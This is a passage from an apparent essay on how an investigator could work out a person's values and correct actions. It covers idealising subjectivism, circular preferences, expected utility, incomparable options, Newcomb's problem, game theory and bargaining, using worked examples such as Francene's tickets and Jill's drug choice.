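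Carlsmith assumes that people have no such slot, only a tangle of beliefs, desires and habits of thought. Idealising subjectivism therefore needs a process of improvement that turns the tangle into something that can serve the same purpose as the slot. It is hard to check whether a process has done this properly. An engineer who upgrades the machine can look in the slot to see whether the instruction has changed. But if Ben reflects for a year and ends up caring only about money, no one can check in the same way whether reflection uncovered his values or replaced them.

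### Preferences that go in a circle

One of Carlsmith's examples is Francene, who prefers a holiday in New York to one in San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York. Suppose she has a ticket to New York and will pay 10 to swap any ticket for one she prefers.

1. She swaps New York for Los Angeles and is 10 poorer.
2. She swaps Los Angeles for San Francisco and is 20 poorer.
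3. She swaps San Francisco for New York and is 30 poorer.

Francene now has the ticket she started with and has lost 30. Carlsmith supposes that if she thought about this, she would settle on New York first, San Francisco second and Los Angeles last. But dropping any one of her three preferences would break the circle:

| Preference she drops | Ranking that remains |
|---|---|
| Los Angeles over New York | New York, San Francisco, Los Angeles |
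| New York over San Francisco | San Francisco, Los Angeles, New York |
| San Francisco over Los Angeles | Los Angeles, New York, San Francisco |

Consistency gives Francene a reason to drop one of her circular preferences, but not to drop any particular one. She could drop the weakest. If she would pay 50 to go to New York instead of San Francisco, 40 to go to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles, and only 12 to go to Los Angeles instead of New York, she should probably give up the last preference. This rule is sensible, but her weakest preference might be the one she has thought about most carefully.

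An investigator should also ask how the circle arose. Perhaps Francene thinks about museums when she compares New York with San Francisco, and about the weather when she compares Los Angeles with New York. If she scored all three cities on the same list of features, the circle might disappear without anyone having to overrule her.

### What each procedure is meant to correct

Philosophers have proposed several ways of improving a person's values, and most theories combine a few of them. Carlsmith's examples show what each is for:

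| Procedure | What it should correct | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full information | Ignorance and false beliefs | Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, but the puppy is an unconscious robot. |
| Vivid acquaintance | Knowing a fact without taking it in | Denny knows that the price of a grand piano could save several lives, but he would give the money away only if he pictured those lives clearly. |
| Removal of bias | Feelings whose source the person would reject | Betty is passionate about a cause because she wants to impress a friend. |
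| Long reflection | Views that the person hasn't thought through | Cindy tries to raise people's average well-being, but would aim at the total if she saw where her view leads. |
| Coherence | Desires or beliefs that conflict | Giovanni thinks that he must ruin an expensive suit to save a drowning child, that he may buy such a suit instead of saving a distant child, and that the two cases don't differ in any way that matters. |

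Alfred is making an ordinary mistake, because he wants to make a puppy happy and taking a robot to the park won't do it. Carlsmith points out that the other cases are more complicated, because the procedure has to reject some of a person's values or choose between them. Giovanni would give up his belief that the two cases are alike, but another person with the same three beliefs might decide that buying the suit is wrong. Carlsmith suspects that idealising gets much of its appeal from cases like Alfred's.

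### Why improve desires at all

The philosopher David Enoch doubts that people who think desires make things valuable are entitled to improve those desires. He compares this to changing the battery in a watch, which makes sense because there is a correct time that the watch may fail to show. If the watch's reading determined the correct time, any reading would be right and nobody would need to change the battery. Similarly, if Ben's desires make things good for him, Enoch sees no reason to prefer the desires of an improved Ben. He suspects that philosophers prefer improved desires only because people's actual desires lead to conclusions that nobody would accept.

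Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies with the example of someone trying to find their favourite ice cream flavour. They might rinse their mouth between samples and vary the order, so that a trace of toothpaste doesn't spoil the first one. These precautions help them learn what each flavour is like, and nobody has to assume beforehand that one flavour is the correct favourite. Sobel thinks information helps with larger choices in the same way, by giving people an accurate forecast of what each option would be like. A woman may long to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. In a sense, she wants a different marriage that she has imagined.

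Enoch also argued that subjectivists started from the idea that a person's good must appeal to that person as they are, and that a better-informed version of that person is someone else. Sobel answers that visitors to a town happily ask the locals where to eat. It would be odd to refuse such advice because it relies on desires the visitor will have only after tasting the food.

Sobel also considers a simpler explanation of the ice cream test. The taster may have wanted an enjoyable flavour all along, in which case the test only found a means to that end. Enoch answers Sobel's reply in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Sobel seems to have the stronger argument about information, because someone who is wrong about an option is in a poor position to want or reject it. But his argument doesn't justify every procedure in the table. Francene, for example, may know exactly what each of the three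 cities is like and still have circular preferences among them.

### Lives that one person cannot compare

In 1994, Sobel argued that a perfect forecast of every possible life might be impossible. For example, nobody can know firsthand what all of their possible first kisses would be like, because after one, the others would no longer be first kisses.

A LessWrong post by crazy88 and a co-author describes the best solution Sobel could find and why he rejected it. An idealised person would live one life, forget it, live the next, and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel objected that remembering a life is different from living it, especially for someone whose outlook has changed completely, and that the process might drive the person insane. Someone who had known a far better existence might also see their ordinary life as we would see life after a severe brain injury, and advise their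 original self that death would be better. Even an idealised person's outlook would change over time, so it is unclear which moment's advice should count.

The philosopher Connie Rosati raised a related problem, which Norlin (1995) explains. Choosing between a life of sympathy for others and a life of determined insensitivity changes a person's tastes, unlike choosing liquorice ice cream over peach, because each life requires a different kind of person to appreciate it. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that it had no character of its own on which to base a preference.

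Rosati also doubted that people would care what such an adviser wanted. An adviser who could feel how a tactless woman hurts her friends might want her to be kinder. But if the woman herself lacks empathy, she may care no more about this than someone who hates chocolate would care about the wishes of an imaginary self obsessed with it.

Norlin answers that Rosati has shown only that her adviser is hard to imagine, not that it is impossible. Her objections also apply only to theories that require a person to know *everything* about their options. A theory could instead be based on what people would want if they knew as much as they are capable of knowing. This seems a good answer, although it gives up some of Sobel's perfect forecast. Rosati also complains that these theories can't help people decide what kind of person to be, because they identify people with the motives they have now. Beaulieu,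 in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals are among their motives. If the tactless woman wishes she were kinder, she already has a motive for listening to the adviser.

An investigator could consult several advisers instead of asking one to hold every experience. crazy88 and their co-author adapt an idea of Bostrom's in which simulated versions of a person, each developed along a different path, form a parliament. The members vote on what the person should do, and they can trade votes. None of them has to forget anything, and the voting combines their different views. But no member has had all the relevant experiences, and somebody has to choose the members. If most of the paths would drive the person insane, choosing at random might produce a parliament of mostly insane members.

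Voting can also reproduce the problem the parliament was supposed to solve. Suppose Francene's parliament has three members, one for each ranking she could get by dropping one preference. New York beats San Francisco, San Francisco beats Los Angeles, and Los Angeles beats New York, each by two votes to one. Each member is consistent, but their majority decisions form the same cycle that Francene started with.

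The two writers offer the parliament only as a way for an AI to estimate what someone values, not as a definition of it. This makes its faults easier to tolerate, because if Ben has definite values, a slightly unrepresentative parliament may still get close to them. But if the parliament's verdict is what makes something valuable for him, changing one member could change what he should do.

### A self that its original cannot understand

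No human brain could hold full information, so anyone who had it would be a very strange creature. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Its ideal world is full of light bouncing between tiny mirrored machines, which compute something that no human has a concept for. It tells him the computation is a little like happiness, or abstract jazz, but probably not conscious. It also warns him that creating a world of happy puppies playing in the grass instead would be a terrible mistake.

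Carlsmith would agree with his other self if he went through the same process. But he can't tell whether that self has discovered something precious or gone badly astray, and he wonders whether there is a fact of the matter. Few people deciding whether to put down a sick dog would want to consult a galaxy-sized mind that had once been a dog, and it isn't obvious why a person should give much more authority to a mind that had once been human.

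Smaller changes raise the same difficulty. Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. A woman who cares deeply about others learns that it would convert her too. She now regards the book as a kind of brainwashing, but if she read it, as full information seems to require, she would think it had opened her eyes.

One way to recognise brainwashing is to ask whether the method would have worked for any conclusion. If a flashing pattern could make people believe anything, nobody should trust what it makes them believe. The novel could pass this test, because it might persuade people only because of what is in it. Some ordinary attachments would fail. People tend to love the town they grew up in, and would have loved a different town if they had grown up there. Ben's love of his mother's house is probably similar,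 and few people would call it brainwashing.

The order of events may also matter. If the woman reads the novel at twenty, it may shape the friends she makes and the way she reads every later book. If she reads it at sixty, she might find it clever and forget it. So she could end up with different values even if full information includes the same books and experiences in both cases.

### Who chooses the procedure

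Carlsmith considers three ways of choosing between procedures, and finds problems with all of them.

Full information is the most promising candidate for a procedure that is best whatever the agent thinks of it, because a fully informed person isn't missing any facts. But if Hume was right that people can't work out from facts alone what to want for its own sake, then knowing every fact won't be enough for Ben to decide how to weigh the house against his wish to leave the past behind. Philosophers could also borrow standards from science, such as a preference for simple theories. Simplicity is useful in science if the truth is often simple, but that reason doesn't apply to Ben's values if there is no truth about them until the procedure has produced it.

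Alternatively, Ben could use whichever procedure he already trusts, such as a month of thinking alone or a long talk with his family. Carlsmith raises three objections:

- **Ben may be torn between procedures.** Telling him to settle this by the best procedure is like telling a committee that can't agree on a voting system to vote on it using the best one.
- **Wishes about desires may not deserve special authority.** Carlsmith's Harriet has a cruel desire for a colleague to fail, and also wishes that she didn't have it. Both are desires, and it isn't obvious why the second should win.
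- **Ben could never be wrong about the procedure.** Some people would choose to stop inquiring early and keep their false beliefs for good, which seems to be a mistake that a theory of this kind ought to recognise.

Harriet's friendships and her sense of fairness probably support her wish to be rid of the cruel desire, while very little else she values supports the desire. The wish should then take priority because it has more support among her other values, whether or not it is a desire about desires. This is only a partial answer, because it won't help if a person's other values are evenly divided.

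Lastly, Ben could use the procedure that he would choose if he were idealised, but then he needs to know how to idealise himself before he chooses. It isn't enough that a procedure would lead him to approve of it. If somebody brainwashed Ben into wanting nothing but paperclips, he would be grateful, since it led him to the cause he now cares about. Carlsmith also finds that he never knows where to stop idealising. If ten copies of him thought for a thousand years, and ten more checked every step, he could still ask why there weren't a hundred copies, or who was checking the checkers.

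One reader of Carlsmith's essay suggested taking small steps instead. Ben could start by getting some sleep and settling his most urgent worries, then decide what to do next once he is calmer. This is good practical advice, because the early steps would be acceptable under almost any procedure. But as the reader accepts, Ben would still face the hard choices between procedures after dealing with the obvious problems.

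### Obeying an ideal self

Carlsmith's remaining worry is that idealising makes people too passive. Suppose Ben thinks he should do whatever he would do if he had full information, and one day he has it. What he should do now depends on what he would do, which in turn depends on what he thinks he should do. He can get out of this loop only by making a decision, which he can't do as long as he thinks his task is to copy someone else's.

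Carlsmith concludes that some choices create a person's values instead of revealing them. A friend of his was distressed that his own idealised self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend doesn't have to accept such a self as an authority. What he would become is one more fact about him, and he can decide how to respond to it.

Critics may say that a choice is arbitrary if no standard makes it right or wrong, like picking one of two identical tins. Carlsmith admits that he has no complete reply, but he points out that people care which life they lead, whereas they are indifferent between the tins. His view also leaves plenty for an investigator to discover. For example, Alfred is wrong about his robot whatever else he decides to value. But if Ben hasn't settled how much the past should matter to him, the investigator would mislead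 him by telling him what he "really" wants. It would be more honest to describe where each procedure would probably take him and let him choose.

### Preferences based on commitments

It may be possible to settle some conflicts without appealing to an idealised self. In *Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioural Welfare Economics*, DesRoches considers Joe, who can afford either cake or fruit in a cafeteria. Joe cares about his health, but he tends to choose the cake when it is prominently displayed, and regrets it later when he looks in the mirror. Many economists would say that he "truly" prefers fruit. Others object that Joe also values small pleasures and spontaneity, so it isn't clear why his later regret should override his choice in the cafeteria.

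DesRoches proposes looking for a value commitment. Joe has one if he thinks he has good reasons to care about his health, feels motivated to pursue it, and keeps caring about it across situations, including when he reflects on it. Joe's "values-based preferences" are the ones he expresses when he follows a plan that fits this commitment. He already has these preferences, so nobody needs to work out what he would want if he knew everything.

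Suppose Joe will face 100 choices between cake and fruit. At each choice, he wants cake this time and fruit on every other occasion. If he acts on this each time, he will eat 100 slices of cake, even though he always prefers 100 pieces of fruit to 100 slices of cake, including when the cake is in front of him. This gives DesRoches a reason to call these choices mistakes without having to trust the Joe at the mirror.

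Joe could drink a litre of water before he goes in, to weaken his cravings, but this would be uncomfortable. DesRoches thinks he would do better to be resolute and stick to the plan he chose at the outset, because he would eat the same fruit without the discomfort. This advice helps only if Joe can stick to his plan. If he can't, he may need the water.

A resolute Joe can still eat cake sometimes. His plan might allow a few slices, since 99 healthy choices and one unhealthy one still make a healthy diet. He can also reconsider his commitment and give it up. And he can make an exception for an unusually strong craving, if he would be willing to give in to every craving that strong. If he feels such cravings only at weddings, which account for three of his 100 choices, he may be content with three slices of cake and 97 pieces of fruit.

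DesRoches admits that this approach works only for people who have such a commitment, and mainly for problems of self-control. It also helps little when two commitments conflict. Anna may be committed both to opening a bakery and to being a good sister. The first is a reason not to abandon her plans after one discouraging talk with the bank, and the second is a reason not to deceive Ben, but neither determines how much of the bakery she should give up for his sake. Commitments can also rest on mistakes. Betty might be committed to her cause for years without noticing that she only wanted to impress her friend.

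### When the procedures agree

An investigator can sometimes reach an answer without deciding which procedure is best. Carlsmith thinks that hardly any of his possible idealised selves would devote themselves to eating bricks or torturing cats, so he would be making a mistake if he did either. Similarly, people who can't agree on a voting system can still reject one that would be a disaster for all of them. If Francene likes staying at home less than any of the three cities, all three of her possible rankings put a city first, so she should go to one of them even though it isn't settled which.

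Suppose the investigator tries several procedures on Ben, who can keep the house, sell it to a cousin who would let the family visit, or sell it to a developer who would knock it down:

| Procedure | Ben's ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Reading the surveyor's report and the accounts | Keep, cousin, developer |
| Spending a week alone in the house | Keep, cousin, developer |
| Thinking about it for six months | Cousin, keep, developer |
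| Following his commitment to family gatherings | Cousin, keep, developer |

Every procedure ranks selling to the developer last. The procedures give different results for how much the house itself matters to Ben, but different values can lead to the same choice. Whether he should prefer keeping the house to selling it to the cousin still depends on which procedure is used.

Agreement like this is evidence of what Ben values only if the procedures could have disagreed. Four versions of the same questionnaire would probably have given the same ranking even if the questions were badly worded. The investigator should also choose the procedures before seeing their results. Dropping the two that put the cousin first would leave two that agree, but their agreement would show nothing about what Ben values.

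Trusting the procedures without knowing whether they agree could lose Ben something that matters to him now, for example if he is certain that he doesn't want to cheat his sister and following a procedure changed his mind. Someone might argue that he has nothing to lose, because he gains by following the procedures if they agree and no answer is better than any other if they don't, but this overlooks what he already cares about. He has much less to lose by letting a procedure settle questions on which he has no firm view, such as whether he would mind the cousin repainting the kitchen.

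## Working out the correct action

An agent usually has to choose before it knows how things will turn out, so knowing exactly what it values isn't enough to work out what it should do. The philosopher Frank Jackson's example of a doctor shows what else an investigator needs. Mason (2013) discusses the example at length in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*.

Jill is treating John for a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it without curing it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure him completely and the other will kill him, and Jill has no way to tell which is which. (Jackson says only that A is very likely to help, but treating it as certain makes the sums simpler.)

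### Expected utility

On the standard theory, Jill should choose the act with the highest expected utility, as the man did when he gave his sister penicillin. Suppose Jill assigns a utility of 100 to a cure, 80 to relief and −400 to death, and thinks B and C are equally likely to be the cure.

- Drug A scores 1 × 80 = 80.
- Drug B or C scores 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−400) = −150.

Jill should therefore prescribe A. She should switch to B only if she becomes more than 96% sure that it is the cure, since 0.96 × 100 + 0.04 × (−400) = 80.

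The same sum shows how an investigator could arrive at the figure of 80. The investigator sets a cure at 100 and death at −400, then asks Jill how likely a cure would have to be before she would be as happy with the gamble as with certain relief. If she answers 96%, relief has a utility of 80. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that utilities of this kind exist for any agent whose preferences meet four conditions:

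- Of any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- If it likes one gamble at least as much as a second, and the second at least as much as a third, it likes the first at least as much as the third.
- If it ranks three gambles, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good to it as the middle one.
- Its preference between two gambles stays the same if somebody mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with the same third gamble.

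The proof does not determine a unique scale for utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) compares this to temperature, which we can measure in Celsius or Fahrenheit. As with rewards, doubling all of Jill's utilities or adding 10 to each would not change her choice.

Suppose a colleague of Jill's wants only to publish a report of a complete cure. He gives a cure a utility of 100 and every other outcome, including John's death, a utility of 0. A then scores 0, while B and C each score 0.5 × 100 = 50, so he should prescribe either B or C. Jill has one correct action and her colleague has two, even though the facts and probabilities are the same for both doctors.

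The colleague's values are appalling, but decision theory doesn't exclude them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes the subject as a minimal account of rationality, which sets aside the question of which desires are appropriate. Anyone who thinks the colleague is wrong to gamble with John's life needs a standard other than the colleague's own values. They can instead point out that Jill has excellent reasons to stop him.

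### The best outcome and the best bet

Suppose B is the cure. Prescribing it would have the best result by Jill's own values, although A is the better bet given her information. Philosophers disagree about which drug Jill should prescribe. Objectivists think the right action is the one that would actually have the best consequences. Prospectivists think it is the one that would be rational to choose given what the agent can know.

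Jackson thinks Jill should obviously prescribe A, even though she knows that another drug would turn out better. Fred Feldman, who has discussed a case with the same structure, insists that the right choice is still the drug that would turn out best. Mason tests Feldman's view with a case in which the risky choice may turn out best. A driver speeds through a junction at night to get home sooner, knowing there is a small chance of a fatal crash. If no car is coming, objectivists such as Feldman have to say that she did nothing wrong, as long as the time she saved did some good.

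Mason points out that people use "right" in both ways. If Jill later learned that John's blood type determined which drug would cure him, she might say that B would have been the right choice. John might still say that she was right to give him the safe drug. But *Perspectivism and the Argument from Guidance* maintains that a dispute remains even if "ought" has more than one sense. This seems correct, because someone deciding what to do can't follow both senses when they conflict. Jill can't follow the instruction to give John the drug that will cure him, because she doesn't know which one it is.

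Prospectivism can run into the same trouble. In an example by Holly Smith, a doctor, Harry, has to choose between three treatments. He knows that at worst the patient would lose a foot with the first, the left hand with the second and the right hand with the third, but he doesn't know how likely each loss is. A colleague who does know tells him that the first treatment is not the best bet. Harry still can't tell which of the others is, and one of them might be far worse than the first. Mason answers that if the best bet depends on an agent's actual beliefs, the colleague has only told Harry about the best bet given the *colleague's* beliefs.

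An agent's actual beliefs can be crazy, however, so Mason prefers to ask what a reasonable person in the agent's position would believe. Her version also uses a reasonable understanding of what is valuable. A defender of the per-agent position can accept reasonable beliefs and probabilities, but has to replace reasonable values with the agent's own.

The phrase "the act with the best consequences" also may not always refer to anything. In *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, Hájek argues that on one understanding the phrase makes no sense, and on another it depends on a startling assumption about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. An action's consequences may continue until the end of history. If Jill had given John drug B a minute later, he might have missed his bus home and met his future wife on the next one. It isn't obvious that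 "if she had given him B" refers to a particular one of these histories.

As an agent learns more, her best bet is more likely to be the action with the best outcome. If a blood test would show Jill which drug was the cure, her expected utility would rise from 80 to 100, so she should order the test as long as its drawbacks would reduce her utility by less than 20. If the investigator already knows that B is the cure, the most useful thing to do is tell her. Once she believes it, B is also her best bet.

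### Options that the agent can't rank

Jill's utilities exist only if she can rank every outcome. Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, describes someone choosing between apple pie and lemon sorbet, who cares only about which tastes better to them right now. After trying both, they may find that neither does. The usual conclusion would be that the two taste equally good, but the "small-improvement argument" casts doubt on this:

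1. The pie tastes neither better nor worse than the sorbet.
2. Pie with whipped cream tastes better than plain pie.
3. Pie with whipped cream still doesn't taste better than the sorbet.
4. If the pie and the sorbet tasted equally good, anything that tasted better than the pie would also taste better than the sorbet. So they don't taste equally good.
5. The pie is therefore neither better than the sorbet, nor worse, nor equally good.

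No single utility function can represent these judgements. They aren't circular, as Francene's were, so the diner doesn't have to drop any of them to be consistent. The same pattern occurs in larger choices. In Joseph Raz's example, a person could succeed as a lawyer or as a clarinettist and finds neither career better. The person would probably still find neither better if the legal career were slightly improved.

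One reply is that the person doesn't know which option is better. Chang answers that people have a special authority about what tastes better to them at the moment. For choices where they lack this authority, she thinks they can still be sure enough to act. Someone on the way to work can be sure enough that the kitchen light is off without going back to check, although they would need to be much surer that they hadn't left a baby in the car. Similarly, a person can be sure enough that neither of two careers is better and that the two aren't equal.

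Another reply is that "better" is vague, like "bald". Some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs won't help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* reports that supporters of this reply consider it simpler, since everyone already accepts that words are vague. Chang objects that if it were merely indeterminate which career was better, picking one arbitrarily would always be rational, and the choice would not be hard in the way it seems.

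If the diner is only ignorant, there is still one correct dessert for an investigator to find. On the other accounts, the investigator can find at most a set of options that the diner's values permit.

One way to work out this set is to describe the agent with several utility functions instead of one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares them to members of a committee. Suppose Raz's musician could also become a copyright lawyer for an orchestra. One committee member ranks the careers law, copyright, clarinet, and the other ranks them clarinet, copyright, law. A strict rule permits only careers that some member ranks first, which excludes copyright. A looser rule, proposed by the economist Robert Aumann, permits all three, because it excludes a career only if every member prefers the same alternative to it.

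The committee can also give an odd answer when chance is involved. Suppose a waiter tosses a coin to decide which of two covered dishes gets the pie and which gets the sorbet, then puts a free chocolate beside the dish on the right. Every member of the diner's committee gives the right-hand dish a higher expected utility, because each dish is equally likely to contain either dessert and only the right-hand one comes with a chocolate. But the diner knows that they would not prefer the right-hand dish if they could see what was in it, whichever dessert it was, because one chocolate isn't enough to decide between pie and sorbet.

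The strict rule therefore requires the diner to take the dish on the right. Caspar Hare has described another rule, which judges the options separately for each way the coin could have landed and permits either dish. Taking the one on the right seems sensible, since the chocolate is the only difference the diner knows about. But the puzzle shows that two investigators could agree about everything the diner values and still disagree about what the diner may do.

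### Choosing what to stand behind

Chang thinks the pie and the sorbet can be compared after all, by a fourth relation she calls being "on a par". In *Three Dogmas of Normativity*, she imagines people who recognise only "better" and "worse" and call everything else incomparable. If we told one of them that their lecture was exactly as interesting as ours, they wouldn't know whether to feel insulted. We would say they had overlooked equality. Chang suggests that we have similarly overlooked parity, which holds between things very different in kind but in the same neighbourhood of value, such as the thrill of a bungee jump and the pleasure of a hot bath.

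She supports this with an example about creativity. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative than the other. Her example uses a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, that begins with Michelangelo and ends with someone clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart can be compared with the last sculptor, and a tiny increase in creativity shouldn't make comparison impossible at any step back up the series. She concludes that Mozart can be compared with Michelangelo too. Critics can answer that many tiny steps may add up to a large change, as they do when a man goes bald one hair at a time.

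Chang thinks that when two options are on a par, an agent can create a reason to choose one by committing to it, which she describes as putting one's "very self" behind something. If a woman finds careers in philosophy and architecture on a par and commits to philosophy, she then has most reason to become a philosopher. Another woman with the same talents and tastes might commit to architecture instead, and so have most reason to become an architect.

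One objection is that a reason somebody can create at will can't bind them, because they can also get rid of it at will. Chang points out that long-term depression could destroy the philosopher's passion for her subject as well as her commitment to it. And if somebody invented a pill that removed desires, we would not conclude that desires had never given anyone reasons. These comparisons show that a reason can bind a person even if it might disappear, but the objection is about how easily the person can get rid of it. Someone tempted to skip a run can drop a commitment to exercise on the spot, but would need the pill to remove their desire to be fit.

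If Chang is right, no investigator could discover the woman's correct career before she commits to one, however much evidence they had. Carlsmith reached a similar conclusion about people whose values are unfinished. But Chang's claim also applies to someone whose values are complete, if two of her options are on a par. The investigator could still discover that both careers are open to her and that a third would be a mistake.

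Chang also thinks standard decision theory is mistaken at its foundations, because it recognises only three ways to rank options and treats reasons as something to discover. This criticism makes no practical difference for an agent like Jill, who can rank all her outcomes.

### When the theories disagree

Different theories of rational choice may imply different actions, even for an agent that can rank everything. One reason is that they differ on what to do when the probabilities are unknown. In an example by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". If the prizes are the same, no single set of probabilities explains both choices, because the first requires the chance of black to be below a third and the second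 requires it to be above a third.

Some theorists think these people are making a mistake, while others think they are reasonably judging each bet by its lowest possible expected utility. If winning is worth 1, that value is 1/3 for red and 0 for black, so people who judge this way prefer red. They also prefer "black or yellow", where it is 2/3, to "red or yellow", where it is 1/3. Most people make these same choices.

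This cautious rule would not change what Jill should do, because the lowest possible score for B or C is now −400. But it changes the advice to her colleague if he refuses to put a probability on B being the cure. B might have no chance of curing John, so its lowest score is 0, and the same is true of C. If he tosses a coin to choose between them, he has a half chance of giving John the cure, whichever drug it is, so his expected utility is guaranteed to be 50. The cautious rule therefore requires him to toss the coin, while the standard theory with even odds lets him pick either drug without one.

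Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick made famous in 1969, causes a deeper disagreement. An agent that cares only about money sees an open box containing $1,000 and a closed box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. It may take only the closed box or take both. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has already predicted the agent's choice. It put the million in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left the box empty.

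An agent that reasons *evidentially* treats its own choice as evidence about what is in the closed box:

- One box has an expected value of 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000.
- Two boxes have an expected value of 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 11,000.

An agent that reasons causally considers what its choice can bring about. The closed box is already full or empty, so its choice can't change the contents. If x is the probability that the box is full, taking only the closed box is worth x × 1,000,000 and taking both is worth x × 1,000,000 + 1,000. Taking both is worth 1,000 more whatever x is, so this agent should take both.

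Supporters of evidential reasoning point out that people who take one box usually leave much richer. Supporters of causal reasoning answer that the predictor rewards a certain kind of person, and by the time anyone has to choose, it is too late to become that kind of person. They add that in ordinary life, too, an action can be evidence of something it doesn't cause. If a gene causes both a liking for chewing gum and a disease, chewing gum is evidence of the disease, but giving it up won't prevent the disease. Evidentialists can reply that somebody who notices the craving already has this evidence, and chewing the gum adds nothing to it.

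The agent's values can't settle this, since it wants as much money as possible on either theory. Wei Dai's last possibility, that there are no facts even about what is rational, would mean there is no correct number of boxes to take. An investigator could ask which way of reasoning the agent would endorse after reflection, but the answer might depend on how the agent reflects.

Evidential and causal reasoning disagree about fewer choices than it might seem. Both recommend A in Jill's case, because her decision to prescribe B is not evidence that B is the cure. They also agree about Newcomb's problem if the agent can act before the prediction, because it could then train itself to take only one box, which would *cause* the predictor to put the million in that box.

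### When the result depends on someone else

Other agents create a different difficulty. Suppose Anna and Ben agree to meet for dinner, forget to say where, and can't reach each other. Anna prefers restaurant A and Ben prefers restaurant B, but both would rather eat together than apart. In this table, Anna's utility comes first in each pair:

| | Ben goes to A | Ben goes to B |
|---|---|---|
| Anna goes to A | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
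| Anna goes to B | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Game theorists call a pair of choices an equilibrium if neither person could do better by changing their own choice alone. Meeting at A is an equilibrium, and so is meeting at B. In a third equilibrium, each goes to their own favourite with a probability of 2/3. If Ben does this, Anna can expect 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 from going to A and 2/3 × 1 = 2/3 from going to B, so she has no reason to change, and the same is true of Ben. But they would meet only 4 times in 9, and each would expect less than the 1 they could get by meeting at the other's favourite.

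Under expected utility theory, Anna should go to A if she thinks there is more than a 1 in 3 chance that Ben will be there. But Ben's choice depends on where he expects to find her, which depends on where he thinks she expects to find him. Knowing each other's values perfectly doesn't resolve this circularity. A shared history might, for instance if they always ate at A when their mother was alive.

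The prisoner's dilemma has no such gap. Suppose each of two arrested partners wants only to spend as few years in prison as possible. If both keep silent, they get 1 year each, and if both testify, they get 5 each. If only one testifies, that one goes free and the other gets 10. Testifying saves 1 year if the partner keeps silent and 5 years if the partner testifies, so neither has to guess what the other will do. The standard answer is therefore that both should testify, and they each serve 5 years when they could have served 1 by both keeping silent. A defender of the per-agent position has to accept that two agents can both act correctly and both end up worse off by their own values than if neither had acted correctly.

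This answer depends on the prisoners' values. If each cared about the other's years in prison as much as their own, each would try to minimize the total. They serve 2 years in total if both keep silent, and 10 otherwise. Keeping silent would therefore be better if the other prisoner kept silent, and no worse if the other testified.

It also depends on causal reasoning. Suppose the prisoners are so alike that each is 99% likely to do whatever the other does. A prisoner who reasons evidentially would expect 1.09 years in prison from keeping silent (0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 10) and 4.95 years from testifying (0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 0), and so would keep silent.

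### Dividing the gains

People who can talk and make binding agreements can avoid some of these bad results. Anna and Ben could toss a coin to choose the restaurant, which would give each an expected utility of 1.5. The prisoners could agree to keep silent, but each would have a reason to break the agreement unless somebody enforced it.

Bargaining theories pick one agreement when many are possible. Suppose Anna and Ben would have 100,000 more to share if they settled their dispute about the house out of court. Ben values each extra 1,000 equally. Anna does too, up to the 50,000 she needs for her bakery, but she has no use for more. Both would accept almost any division rather than go to court, so their values alone don't determine how much each should get.

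John Nash proposed in 1950 that bargainers should maximise the product of their gains. Under his rule, Anna and Ben should split the money equally, because that gives the largest product. With gains in thousands, 50 × 50 is 2,500, while 40 for Anna and 60 for Ben gives 2,400. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975 that each should get the same fraction of the most they could have hoped for. Anna could have hoped for 50 and Ben for 100, so Anna should get about 33 and Ben about 67, two thirds of the maximum for each.

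Both theories assume that the bargainers shouldn't waste possible gains, that people in identical positions should get equal shares, and that changing the scale of somebody's utilities shouldn't affect the result. Nash also assumed that ruling out agreements the bargainers wouldn't have chosen shouldn't change their choice. If Anna could use any amount, his answer would be 50 each. Her limit only rules out larger gains for her, so his answer is still 50 each. Kalai and Smorodinsky instead assumed, roughly, that someone whose opportunities improve shouldn't end up with less.

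None of these assumptions follows from what Anna and Ben want. Nash's rule also gives a larger share to whoever would do better without an agreement. If Ben could get 20,000 without one, the product of their gains would be highest with 40,000 for Anna and 60,000 for him. This may be a realistic prediction, but Anna could reasonably deny that the division is fair. From her point of view, the correct action is to ask for the most that Ben will accept, which depends partly on how firmly he expects her to insist.

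### Acting without being sure of the values

An investigator will rarely be certain of an agent's values. Suppose Ben has asked the investigator to decide for him, and the evidence leaves a 60% chance that he loves the house itself and a 40% chance that he mainly wants the family gatherings.

| Option | Utility if he loves the house | Utility if he wants the gatherings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
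| Keep the house | 100 | 20 | 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 = 68 |
| Sell to the cousin, who lets the family visit | 80 | 70 | 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 70 = 76 |
| Sell to the developer and rent a cottage | 0 | 100 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 100 = 40 |

The investigator could act on the most likely account of Ben's values and keep the house. This is simple, but it ignores how badly things could go if the account is wrong. The result also depends on how the investigator divides up the possibilities. Suppose Ben might love the house for its own sake or because it reminds him of his mother, and each has a probability of 30%. Wanting the gatherings, at 40%, is now the most likely single account, so under this method the investigator should sell to the developer, although the evidence about Ben hasn't changed.

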